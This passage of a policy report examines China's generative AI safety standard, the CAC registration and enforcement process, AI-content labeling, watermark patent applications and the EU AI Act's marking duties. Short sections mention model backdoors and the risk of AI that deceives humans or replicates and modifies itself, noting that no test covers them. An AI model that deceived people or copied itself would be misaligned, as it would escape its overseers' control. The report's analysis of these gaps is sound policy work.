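"For reference" means that the number is in an appendix that creates no requirement of its own. In the Chinese original of the final standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the list of risks and the test methods are both in such appendices, and only the 5% limit and the 90% rate are in the main text. A company could therefore argue that it may test its training data another way, although GB/T 45652 has the 96% and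 98% marks in its main text. The argument might not help much in practice, because officials may expect the methods in the appendix when the company registers its service.

Some revisions replaced impossible requirements with achievable ones. The first draft required that output "shall not contain erroneous content", but from February 2024 on, providers only had to take measures to reduce errors. The first draft also required a mix of Chinese and foreign training data, and CSET's translators read this as an order to use more foreign-language material. Later versions require a mix only if the provider uses foreign data, so a company can now train on domestic data alone.

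Other changes removed protections. The first draft required daily limits on how often and how long minors could talk to a chatbot, with a password to exceed them. The final standard requires only that guardians be able to set such limits. The drafters also dropped a rule that annotators must have enough time for each task, and another that kept information blocked under Chinese law out of training data.

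The final standard loosens several restrictions on how companies build and run their services but makes the tests more thorough. Providers must check 4,000 items of each type of training data, so one that trains on text, images, audio and video must check 16,000, four times as many as before. The standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and adds rules for models that run on phones and other devices. For most provisions, Appendix B now describes which records an assessor should examine and what result counts as a pass.

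### Dangers without a test

The February 2024 document was the only version to mention the most severe risks. It told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. These warnings came in a general paragraph with no test, threshold or question bank, so a provider could comply without measuring anything. The paragraph was gone three months later, and the final standard has nothing similar.

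Some of these dangers could fall under the existing list. A request for malware might count as endangering national security or as other content prohibited by law, and instructions for a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism. But the standard doesn't require any questions on either subject. Deception and self-replication don't fit the list, because they concern what a model does rather than what an answer contains. To test for them, an assessor might give the model tools and a task and watch how it behaves, but Appendix B has no test of that kind.

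The scoring also gives all bad answers the same weight. If a provider did include a question about nerve agents and its model answered with a working recipe, that answer would count the same as a joke about old people, as one of the 100 failures allowed in a sample of 1,000.

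## Registration, enforcement and results in China

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so its question banks and pass marks don't bind anyone directly. They matter because a company must register a chatbot or image generator with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public, and the application must include much of the material the standard describes.

### From application to registration number

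The procedure is stricter than the text of the rules suggests. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which introduced the filing duty, give a company ten working days after launch to file, but officials test generative AI models before launch. The most detailed account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. It draws on conversations between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes a "dual filing" system, in which companies file with both the central CAC and its provincial office.

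For a new public model, the process works roughly like this:

1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC. Bit Wise's sources considered this largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and prepares a safety self-assessment report, a service agreement, its rules for data annotation, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It submits these documents to the CAC office in its province and gives officials test accounts.
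4. The officials try out the model. (Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies for this.) If the answers don't satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, an excerpt from an article in the magazine WIRED.
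6. The CAC adds the service to its public list, and the company displays the model's name and registration number in its product.

The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, such as whether a company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask. They also said the procedure kept changing, so a company that applies today may have a different experience.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Bit Wise cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies now only have to register their safety assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. Sheehan's description fits better for a new public model. A company can't formally fail, but it can spend a long time adjusting its model and trying again without a registration number.

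Apps that only call a registered model through a programming interface go through a separate procedure (*dengji*) instead of full registration (*bei'an*). The provincial office lists these apps itself. This procedure is closer to what Zhang describes.

### How the standard becomes a condition of launch

Among the documents in the second step, the annotation rules, keyword library and test bank correspond to parts of GB/T 45654. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the standard's 2024 predecessor also set out requirements for the safety assessment. According to Briefly, applicants must show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk, the same number as in the standard's Appendix A.

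A company therefore has to register before it launches and complete an assessment before it registers, and in practice it needs the standard to carry out the assessment. Most companies will find it easier to follow the standard's list than to design their own tests. A company could argue that the Interim Measures don't mention GB/T 45654 and submit its own tests, but it would have to persuade an official who is probably working from that list.

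Good scores on the standard's tests don't guarantee registration, because officials also run their own tests. The CAC hasn't published its questions, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected them to focus on prohibited content. An official with a test account would probably notice a model that fails on separatism, even if its reported scores are good, but might miss one that reveals trade secrets.

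### How many services have registered

By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 1,245 generative AI services, and provincial offices had listed 955 apps and features that use registered models. Both figures come from the CAC's notice on registrations in September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), with the 2024 figures calculated by subtracting the 2025 additions.

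| Date | Registered services | Locally listed apps and features |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC registered about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Some of these services belong to foreign companies. In July 2026 the CAC announced the registration of seven AI services that run on phones, including those of Apple and Samsung, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

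These totals don't show how hard it is to register, because the CAC publishes only successful applications. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of which were registered. But as Bit Wise points out, research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

### Differences between provinces

Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said the offices only pass documents to Beijing. Both may be true, depending on the province. OCPL reports that the provincial assessments "differ in rigour" but gives no examples, and there are no published pass rates by province.

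Beijing's office guides companies through the process one-on-one. By February 2026 this had reduced the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), and the city had 216 registered models. A month earlier, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) put its share at 30% of the national total. Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, had 266 registered services by 24 November, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). A high number mostly reflects how many AI companies a province has. It could also mean that the office is lenient or efficient, but the totals don't show which.

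Beijing's government presents its number of registrations as an economic achievement, so the officials who are supposed to hold back an unsafe model also have a reason to get local companies registered quickly.

The provinces also enforce the rules in different ways. According to the CAC's July 2026 account of its AI campaign, Zhejiang made companies improve how their models judge what a request means and retest the models frequently, while Jiangsu opened a channel for the public to report missing labels and poisoned training data. Guangdong combined technical searches with site visits and summoned companies that broke the rules.

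### App stores as a checkpoint

Article 7 of the Labeling Measures requires app stores to ask every developer whether an app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's documents on labeling before listing the app. In 2026, Huawei's store added a special review of both registration and labels. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of already listed apps, according to the CAC's September 2026 report on the campaign.

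Retesting matters because a developer can submit correct documents and then remove the labels in an update. The CAC hasn't published how many apps the stores rejected or how often the retests found a problem. App stores can't check services that people use through a website.

### Campaigns by the CAC and the police

The CAC enforces its rules largely through campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). It sets the priorities, and provincial offices and platforms search for violations. In April 2025, before the labeling rules took effect, it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. In February 2026 it announced a crackdown on false information without AI labels, according to Merits & Tree's digest for that month.

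A larger campaign began in April 2026. The first phase targeted unregistered models, weak safety filters, data poisoning and missing labels. The second phase, which the CAC reported on in September, targeted false information, impersonation, violent and vulgar material, harm to children and fake accounts.

| | First phase (reported 6 July) | Second phase (reported 2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, apps and other AI products | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
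| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalized | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |

In the first phase, the authorities also had sellers' listings for more than 1,300 AI products taken down, along with nine open-source data sets.

The CAC doesn't break these numbers down by offense, so it is unclear how many of the 14,000 products lacked a label or a registration. Many of the second-phase cases would have been violations even if correctly labeled, including accounts that rewrote classic novels as crude AI videos, faked disaster and rescue scenes, or made public figures appear to kiss. The campaign was small compared with the volume of posts. OCPL reports that people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, and the two phases together removed fewer than 12 million items in about five months.

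The CAC also used its July report to praise MiniMax for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, and Zhipu for checking for conversations whose intent changes over several turns. GB/T 45654 does not require test questions on either topic, so the campaign apparently encouraged some work that the standard leaves out.

The Ministry of Public Security runs its own campaigns, called *Jingwang* ("cleaning the web"). OCPL explains that the police mainly pursue people who use AI to make fake news and may warn, summon or punish them. The offense is the false story, and a missing label is at most an additional fault. It is unclear how the police and the CAC refer cases to each other, and their responsibilities overlap, according to ministry research.

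### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

The Labeling Measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws and rules. Two cases that the CAC published in September 2026 give an idea of the results.

A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app within the messaging service WeChat, that offered a chatbot and an image generator. Neither its output nor exported files had visible labels, and the output had no metadata giving the provider's name or code and a content number. The company also hadn't met the requirements for a safety assessment. The authorities ordered the mini-program taken offline.

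The second company, in Jiangsu, ran two websites that passed users' questions to several companies' models. It had no model of its own, but the CAC found that it should have carried out a safety assessment, so a company that uses someone else's model must also assess its service. The local office issued a warning, ordered the company to correct the problem and told it to discipline those responsible.

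Neither AI case ended in a fine. The CAC published both alongside eight cases on hacking, data leaks and personal information, six of which ended in fines. One possible reason is that the CAC based the two AI cases on departmental rules, while the fined companies had broken statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Merits & Tree noted that an amended version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new provision on AI safety and development, but the CAC didn't cite it in either AI case.

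Losing a service can cost a company more than a fine. But the CAC spared the companies' reputations by not naming them, and neither seems to be a major developer. The CAC lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as possible penalties for AI services that refuse to correct violations. Experts quoted in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, said the penalties for labeling violations still needed to be clearer.

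Other authorities can act under their own laws. In autumn 2025, for example, Beijing officials acted on the city's first case of false advertising made with AI, according to Merits & Tree.

### 150 billion labels

The CAC's Yu Yonghe reported the main official results in the article that Geopolitechs translated. In the first four months of the labeling rules, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Wenxin and other major services labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and gave users more than 1 billion files containing labels. Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Bilibili, Rednote, Weibo and other platforms added notices to more than 220 million items.

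These figures show that large companies built the labeling systems and switched them on, an achievement for rules that had just taken effect. Yu doesn't estimate how much AI-generated content is unlabeled, so the labeled share can't be calculated from these figures. Yu also doesn't define a "piece" of content. If every chatbot answer counts as one, most of the 150 billion are probably answers that a single user read once, with a line such as "generated by AI" on the screen.

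The 220 million notices are a better indication of what the public sees. They amount to about 1.8 million a day, but Yu doesn't divide them among the three kinds of notice in Article 6, so we can't tell how many came from metadata, how many from users' declarations and how many from detectors, which make the most mistakes. The total would also include any notices that platforms wrongly put on photographers' work.

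TC260's secretariat surveyed internet users one month after the rules took effect. It found that 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news and video sites, and 60% thought the labels were effective as warnings and helped them identify AI-generated content. Yu doesn't say how many people responded or how the secretariat chose them. The survey also measured only opinions. To find out whether labels help, researchers would have to test whether people correctly judge labeled and unlabeled content, including genuine content without a label.

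Xinhua also reports that a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University found users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content rose by nearly 40% after the rules took effect. The team also found that in one cross-border investigation of fake news, the time needed to trace those responsible fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. Xinhua doesn't give the study's title, name its authors or explain how they measured skepticism. People may have become more skeptical simply because they saw more AI content, since the number of generative AI users in China had nearly doubled in the first half of 2025. Greater skepticism may also lead people to stop believing genuine reports.

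The faster investigation is plausible if the file's label survived, but it is a single case.

### What companies did

An AI-generated digest published with Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists some of the measures companies took to prepare for the deadline. Zhipu's chatbot displayed a notice and added a disclaimer to copied text, although the Labeling Measures don't clearly require the disclaimer. SenseTime labeled its digital humans and gave its business partners documentation for adding labels to their own products. Douyin told creators to declare AI content and said it would look for undeclared content itself. Xinhua reports that the audio platform Ximalaya used spoken notices and written warnings.

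OCPL's July 2026 study found much less consistent results on platforms. In February, a ChinaTalk researcher had found many unlabeled AI videos on Rednote. In early June, after the new campaign had begun, the OCPL study still found many on Rednote and WeChat's video channels. It doesn't count them or estimate their share, so it can't show whether labeling improved between February and June. But its author could easily recognize the June videos as AI-generated, and they were on two of the country's largest platforms nine months after the rules took effect.

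Platforms also flagged work by people who hadn't used AI. Users of Rednote and Weibo complained about notices on texts they had written themselves, often by following a popular template. Digital artists had the same problem, and some livestreamed their work to prove they had made it. Again, no error rate is available, but the complaints show that a wrong notice can waste a creator's time and damage their credibility.

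The differences between platforms partly reflect their business interests. Rednote depends on users believing they are talking to other people, and between January and April 2026 it took action in more than a million cases of AI misuse, including over 800,000 involving accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 involving fake posts. OCPL argues that platforms that earn money from traffic may have less reason to act. It also infers that officials tolerate some violations and use campaigns to keep them within limits. The CAC hasn't described its policy that way, and Yu promises inspections to achieve "comprehensive and standardized implementation".

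Some providers use the lack of a visible label as a selling point. Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, puts watermarks on free users' output and gives paying users clean files. Article 9 allows clean files under certain conditions, so this isn't necessarily a violation. Dramart, another ByteDance service, also offers clean output but explains the legal requirements to users who choose it. Users can also buy label-removal tools on a gray market, where Xinhua found some for less than 10 yuan (about $1.40).

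Chinese companies can also omit labels from services they offer only abroad. The overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 has no visible watermark by default. OCPL notes that people in China can reach this version through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

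## Patents on labeling, watermarking and detection

In early 2026, Chinese universities applied for patents on hidden watermarks for AI-generated images. These applications don't show that the labeling rules prompted the research, but labels that anyone can remove for less than 10 yuan give companies and universities a reason to invent more durable ones. Some of that work should appear in patent applications, though many filed since the rules took effect are probably still unpublished.

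### Why ordinary compliance leaves few patents

In China, a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years. Its numbered claims define what the patent covers. A competitor infringes a claim only by using every element in it, so a claim with a long list of elements is usually narrow.

An invention also has to be new to be patented. GB 45438 published the text of the metadata label, so nobody can now patent the act of writing that text into a file. Anything in the September 2024 draft stopped being new on the day the CAC released it. Inventors can still patent solutions to problems the standard leaves open, such as how to fill in the reserved fields, repair a damaged label or hide the information in the picture itself. A patent search will therefore mostly find work that goes beyond the standard, even if most engineers only comply with it.

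Some companies also prefer secrecy. Chinese law can protect a model's weights, data sets and evaluation data as trade secrets, according to the China chapter of the legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (Chambers, 2026), written by the law firm Haiwen & Partners. The information must have commercial value and not be publicly known, and the company must take reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Submitting it to regulators for registration doesn't normally end the protection, because the regulators don't publish it.

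Secrecy is especially attractive for detectors because a patent application has to explain how the invention works, and a forger can read the explanation. So a platform with no patents on detection may still have a good detector.

### A label in the starting noise

Three universities and one company filed the four patent applications described here. These applications are too few to represent Chinese research, and they do not show what Ant, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or ByteDance have patented. Because they are applications rather than granted patents, examiners may still narrow or reject the claims.

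The most relevant to the labeling standard comes from Zhejiang University. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital watermarking method and device for large-capacity encodable information*, hide metadata in a picture while a diffusion model is generating it. A diffusion model starts with random numbers, called noise, and gradually turns them into an image. The method works like this:

1. A program converts the metadata into ones and zeros.
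2. It adds extra bits so that a reader can correct errors later.
3. It takes a list of random numbers that follow a bell curve and sets each number's sign according to a bit, for example plus for 1 and minus for 0.
4. It adjusts the numbers around a preset boundary, apparently so that a small error won't turn a plus into a minus.
5. That adjustment distorts the bell curve, so a reversible neural network reshapes the numbers into the distribution that the diffusion model expects.
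6. The diffusion model turns the numbers into a picture.

To read the watermark, a program works backward from the picture to estimate the starting noise, then runs the neural network in reverse and checks the signs.

The claims also cover a way to choose the error correction in step 2. The program tries dividing the message into blocks of different lengths and, for each length, calculates how likely the whole message is to fail at an expected error rate. It then picks the setting that meets a reliability target with the fewest extra bits.

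A rough calculation shows why this could matter for Chinese labels. Without spaces or line breaks, the label that company G wrote for its picture of a burning factory has 202 characters, or 1,616 bits. Alibaba Cloud's watermarks hold at most 64. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the starting noise for a 512-by-512 picture consists of

4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers

At one bit per number, about ten copies of G's label would fit, which leaves plenty of room for error correction. A Reed–Solomon code, the type used in QR codes, can expand 101 bytes to 255 and still recover the original if up to 77 of the 255 are wrong. Two such blocks would hold the whole label in 4,080 bits, a quarter of the space.

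Even so, this watermark could not replace the compulsory metadata label. Platforms have to overwrite two of the label's fields, but the watermark's hidden bits are fixed before the picture is generated. A platform would also need the neural network and a suitable diffusion model to read them. The method would be more useful to an investigator with a picture that has lost its metadata, if the company that generated the picture cooperates.

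None of the patent's ten claims mentions GB 45438. In the background section, Li and colleagues cite C2PA on the need for watermarks that can carry enough metadata to trace a picture. C2PA, an international specification, may therefore have influenced this Chinese university's watermark patent as much as Chinese rules did.

### Logos, multiple watermarks and chaos

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimode watermark conversion method and device*, also use a diffusion model's starting noise, but they hide a small image in it, such as a company logo. Their application for Fudan University describes a neural network that breaks the image into features and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The program arranges the results in a matrix, writes each entry as eight bits and puts the bits into the noise. An 8 by 8 matrix would take up 512 bits.

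The program recovers the logo by reading the bits, looking up the codebook entries and repairing the features before decoding them. Repair makes sense for a logo, which people can recognize even if it is slightly damaged, but it would be risky for a provider's code, where one wrong digit could point to a different service. A repair network might also make a weak trace look more convincing than it is, which could matter in a copyright dispute.

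The application's stated aims include protecting copyright, tracing content and preventing abuse. It doesn't implement the standard's label, which consists of text fields.

A third university, Shanghai University, applied for a patent on putting several watermarks into one picture. In the method by Zhu, Tian and Zeng (2026), a program encodes the watermarks by shifting parts of the noise from which it generates the picture. It later estimates the noise from the picture and decodes the watermarks from the shifts. A provider could perhaps use one watermark for its own code and another for the content number. Like the other two methods, this one adds an optional watermark to what the standard requires.

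Hangzhou Lianhui Technology's application, *Multi-mode generation type artificial intelligent watermark embedding and tracing method* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is the most ambitious and the hardest to believe. The method changes a generator's output, so it doesn't depend on diffusion noise. It feeds the watermark's bits into a chaotic system, a set of equations in which a tiny change at the start leads to very different results. It then passes the system's path through a vine copula, a statistical model of how multiple variables depend on one another. This produces a pattern of small disturbances, which the program adds to the content.

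The claims include some impressive numbers. A picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels can carry 4,096 bits, enough for G's label two and a half times over. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely the marked picture matches the original, is above 48 decibels. For ordinary 8-bit images, this means a typical change of

255 / 10^(48/20) ≈ 1

or about one brightness level out of 256, which is very hard to see.

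The claimed error rate is less persuasive. Zhao and colleagues put the "theoretical" rate below one wrong bit in 10^27. This can't be a measured result, because somebody would have to check about 2 × 10^23 pictures to see even one error at that rate. The claims also don't specify whether the calculation allows for compression, cropping or editing, the usual causes of watermark loss. The claims are narrow too, since a competitor could avoid the main one by leaving out the chaotic system.

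In its application, Lianhui criticizes earlier methods for lacking a "unified standard framework". The criticism is fair for watermarks, even though GB 45438 had been in force for four months when the company filed, because the standard gives no common method for making or reading them. Lianhui's method would solve that problem only if other companies also adopted it.

### The 18-month gap

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. As of December 2026, the public record is therefore reasonably complete only for applications filed by about June 2025, before the labeling rules took effect.

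| Event | Date | Normal publication of an application filed that day |
|---|---|---|
| CAC releases the draft standard | 14 September 2024 | March 2026 |
| Final standard appears | 28 February 2025 | August 2026 |
| Standard takes effect | 1 September 2025 | March 2027 |
| Standard has been in force for one year | 1 September 2026 | March 2028 |

Applicants in China can ask for early publication, which probably explains why the four applications are already public. The two filed in April 2026 appeared after 32 days, and the two filed in January after 101 and 125 days.

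Early publication makes recent applications visible but also skews the sample. University researchers may want to publish quickly to show results to a funder, while companies may prefer to keep their applications secret from competitors for the full 18 months. If so, universities will be overrepresented among the visible applications from 2026. Three of those four applications came from universities, which is consistent with this explanation, but four cases are far too few to test it.

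To compare the year before the standard took effect with the year after, researchers will have to wait until about March 2028 for a nearly complete record. By then, companies may also be responding to newer rules.

### Telling the rules apart from the AI boom

If patents on AI labels doubled between 2024 and 2026, the cause could be the rules or just the growth of generative AI. If all generative AI patents also doubled, the share for labeling would not have changed. In December 2024, two months before the final standard appeared, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the country's patent office, published a note on new guidelines for AI-related patent applications and reported that such applications kept increasing.

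The generative AI patent figures that the World Intellectual Property Organization published in 2024 can't settle the question either, because they predate the final standard and the Labeling Measures. PatSnap, a patent-analytics company, reviewed more than 70 patents and papers on techniques ranging from detecting AI artifacts to recording a file's origin on a blockchain. The company warns that the collection isn't a comprehensive view of the industry, so it can't show trends by year or type of applicant.

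A better test would check whether Chinese labeling patents grew faster than both other Chinese generative AI patents and labeling patents elsewhere. If they did, the rules would be a more plausible cause. Searching patent applications for "隐式标识" ("implicit label"), "人工智能生成合成内容标识" ("label for AI-generated synthetic content") or the number GB 45438 could also help identify inventors who had the standard in mind.

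But a patent's wording is an imperfect guide to whether the standard prompted the invention. An engineer may solve a problem raised by the standard and still call the solution a "digital watermark", the older and more common term. A patent attorney may cite the standard to make an existing invention seem more useful. Identifying such cases would require reading a sample of the claims.

Even a clear increase in patents would be weak evidence of greater safety, because an applicant doesn't have to sell the invention or show that the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

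### If the standard came to require a patented method

The foreword to GB 45438, in Geopolitechs's translation, says that parts of the standard may involve patents and that the issuing body isn't responsible for identifying them. This wording is routine in Chinese national standards and doesn't mean that the drafters knew of a patent, but it leaves companies to check for patents themselves.

The most important patents here are "essential" ones, which a company must use to follow the standard. Watermarks are optional, and a company can comply by writing a line of text into a file, so none of the four methods would be essential even if CNIPA granted all the claims.

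Someone could still own an older patent that covers this basic step, but to be valid, it would need a filing date before the relevant part of the standard became public. For anything in the September 2024 draft, applications filed in time were due for publication by March 2026, so a company worried about the basic label can already search for them. It is too early to do the same for newer methods of protecting the label with the reserved fields.

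China's standardization and patent authorities addressed such conflicts in interim provisions issued in December 2013. People who helped draft a national standard had to disclose any essential patents they knew of. A recommended standard could include a patent only if the owner agreed to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with or without a fee. Mandatory standards were generally not supposed to involve patents. If a mandatory standard couldn't avoid a patent and the owner refused to license it, the authorities had to negotiate with the owner. These provisions predate the 2017 Standardization Law and all the AI rules, so companies should check for later changes before relying on them.

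Patent disclosure matters because companies often help write the standards, as 23 of them did for GB/T 45654. The foreword to GB 45438 names no drafters, so an outsider can't compare them with a list of patent owners.

Patents would become a pressing issue if a later version of GB 45438 made watermarks compulsory. If the standard required a single method, every platform could read every provider's watermark, but one owner's patent could become essential to compliance. The standard could instead require only a result, such as a watermark that survives a certain amount of compression. Companies could then choose among methods and avoid an expensive patent, but platforms would need many different detectors.

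A patent owner might earn only modest fees. The major services gave users more than 1 billion files containing labels in the first four months. At a hypothetical fee of 0.01 yuan per file, they would have owed about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), which is not much for a company like ByteDance. The owner might benefit more from a head start, since it would already have working software when its competitors were only starting to implement the standard. Small websites, which the CAC tried to spare from complex watermarking, would have the most trouble negotiating a license or finding a way around the patent.

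### AI rules in patent examination

Patent examiners now consider some of the concerns behind the AI rules, though they don't enforce the labeling rules themselves. CNIPA's Order No. 84, signed on 10 November 2025, revised the examiners' guidelines, effective 1 January 2026. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) compares these guidelines to the manual that American patent examiners use.

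Article 5 of the Patent Law bars patents on inventions that break the law, offend social morality or harm the public interest. In *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*, Xu (2026) writes that examiners used to apply the ban on illegal inventions mainly to products and methods that were themselves criminal or led directly to a crime, such as gambling machines and ways of forging documents. Xu, of the Chinese firm Kangxin Partners, which sponsored the article, explains that a new section extends the test to the steps inside an algorithm, including "data collection, label management, rule setting, decision-support". If any step involves content that is illegal, immoral or harmful to the public interest, the invention can't receive a patent.

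CNIPA gives two examples. In one, a sales system violates the Personal Information Protection Law by collecting images of people's faces in public places for commercial purposes without their consent. In the other, a self-driving car that can't avoid a collision chooses whom to hit based on factors such as age, which CNIPA considers contrary to public morals.

Xu interprets the labels in "label management" as the tags that developers attach to data, such as a person's age or occupation, and not as the notices on AI-generated content that GB 45438 covers. Xu advises applicants to avoid tags that may cause discrimination. Medical and face-recognition systems can't always avoid tags for age or gender, so Xu recommends that patent applications for these systems state whether tag management complies with technical ethics.

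Xu also connects the new section with the Interim Measures, which prohibit discriminatory output and require providers to set rules for annotation. However, CNIPA's guidelines have long defined "laws" in Article 5 as statutes of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, which excludes departmental rules such as the Interim Measures and the Labeling Measures. Both of CNIPA's examples fit this definition, since one relies on a statute and the other on morality. An examiner therefore can't reject an image generator just because the application doesn't mention a visible label.

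Software for removing AI labels would be a harder case. The Deep Synthesis Provisions prohibit removing these labels, but they are also departmental rules, so an examiner would probably have to argue that the invention harms the public interest. The applicant could respond that the software also has lawful uses, such as deleting a photo's location data.

The main effect on inventors of detectors may be more paperwork. Training a program to recognize swapped faces requires real ones, and Chinese law treats facial data as sensitive personal information. Xu recommends that an application describe where the data came from and how the developer told users why it was needed and obtained their consent. Examiners read the full description as well as the claims, so leaving a questionable step out of the claims doesn't solve the problem.

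Applicants also have to show that they have invented more than mathematics. According to Chambers, an abstract algorithm normally needs to be part of a technical solution to a technical problem, and examiners consider the algorithm and the technical features together. Lianhui's chaotic equations would probably fail this test on their own. They have a better chance as part of a method for hiding a traceable mark in a picture, provided the application explains the method well enough for another engineer to carry it out.

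Order No. 84 also requires applicants to name only natural persons, not AI systems, as inventors and to supply truthful identity information for each. Examiners generally don't check who made an invention unless there is evidence that the names are wrong, so an applicant could probably conceal that an AI system did most of the inventing.

All four watermark applications date from after the revised guidelines took effect. Li and colleagues don't limit the kind of metadata their method can hide. A provider could use it to put a customer's account name into every picture, which GB 45438 doesn't require. According to Xu's advice, a patent application for that version would have to explain how the customer had agreed to it.

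## The European Union: a legal duty supported by a voluntary code

All four patent applications describe watermarks, which are optional in China. In the European Union, a company that follows the official code of practice has to put a watermark in almost everything its AI service generates. But the code is voluntary, and the law it supports doesn't prescribe any technique.

That law is Article 50 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It divides the duties between "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", which use those systems professionally.

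### Who must mark and who must disclose

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse et al., 2026) lists three exceptions: tools that only assist with standard editing, systems that don't substantially alter the user's input, and uses authorized by law for fighting crime.

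Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They must give clear notice no later than a person's first exposure to the content. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a less intrusive notice is enough.

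The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "existing" broadly. *Drowning in AI Slop* explains that the word includes things that could plausibly exist, but generally not dragons. The AI-generated mountain landscape, which may or may not need a visible label in China, could therefore be a deepfake in the EU if it looks like a real photograph.

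However, people who use AI for purely personal purposes aren't deployers, which leaves a large gap. Suppose company G offers its image generator in the EU, and a private user posts the picture of the burning factory. G must mark the file, but Article 50 doesn't require the user to disclose anything. In China, the same user would have to declare that the picture is AI-generated.

### The dates now in force

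Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the AI Act to give some providers more time to comply with the marking duty. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026. Newer systems had to comply from the start. The extension didn't apply to deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes.

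Both dates have passed, so the marking duty now covers older and newer systems alike.

The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, only 13 days before Article 50 took effect. They become applicable only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that even after adoption they are non-binding.

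National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. The amended Act generally gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise Google's Gemini app, while a national authority would supervise a small company that built an image app on someone else's model.

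### Four qualities without a definition

Article 50(2) requires providers' technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

Schmitt and colleagues argue that engineers can't test a product against this wording. The provision doesn't specify how much compression a watermark must survive or which other companies' software must be able to read it. It is also unclear who decides what is feasible and when in a system's life they decide it.

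Some companies generate artificial pictures to train other AI models, and the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content could make those pictures less useful. If thousands of them carry the same watermark, a model may learn to recognize the watermark instead of the objects in the pictures. The provider could keep an unmarked version for training and a marked version for people, but that adds cost, and it isn't clear that the law allows it.

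They are less convincing when they read Article 50(2) as also requiring a label that people can understand. That provision mentions only machine-readable marks and detectability. Visible disclosure is a separate duty for deployers.

### What the Code adds

The paper predates the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues completed in June 2026. (The EU has a separate code for general-purpose AI models.) It gives each of the four qualities a more concrete meaning:

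| Quality | What a provider must achieve | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can get and understand the result of a check | An assessment with users; no number |
| Reliable | A check distinguishes the provider's output from other content | Error rates, with no maximum |
| Robust | Marks survive ordinary processing and resist attacks | The same error rates after changes such as compression, cropping or printing and scanning |
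| Interoperable | Checks work across different companies' systems | A common metadata standard now, and a solution for watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

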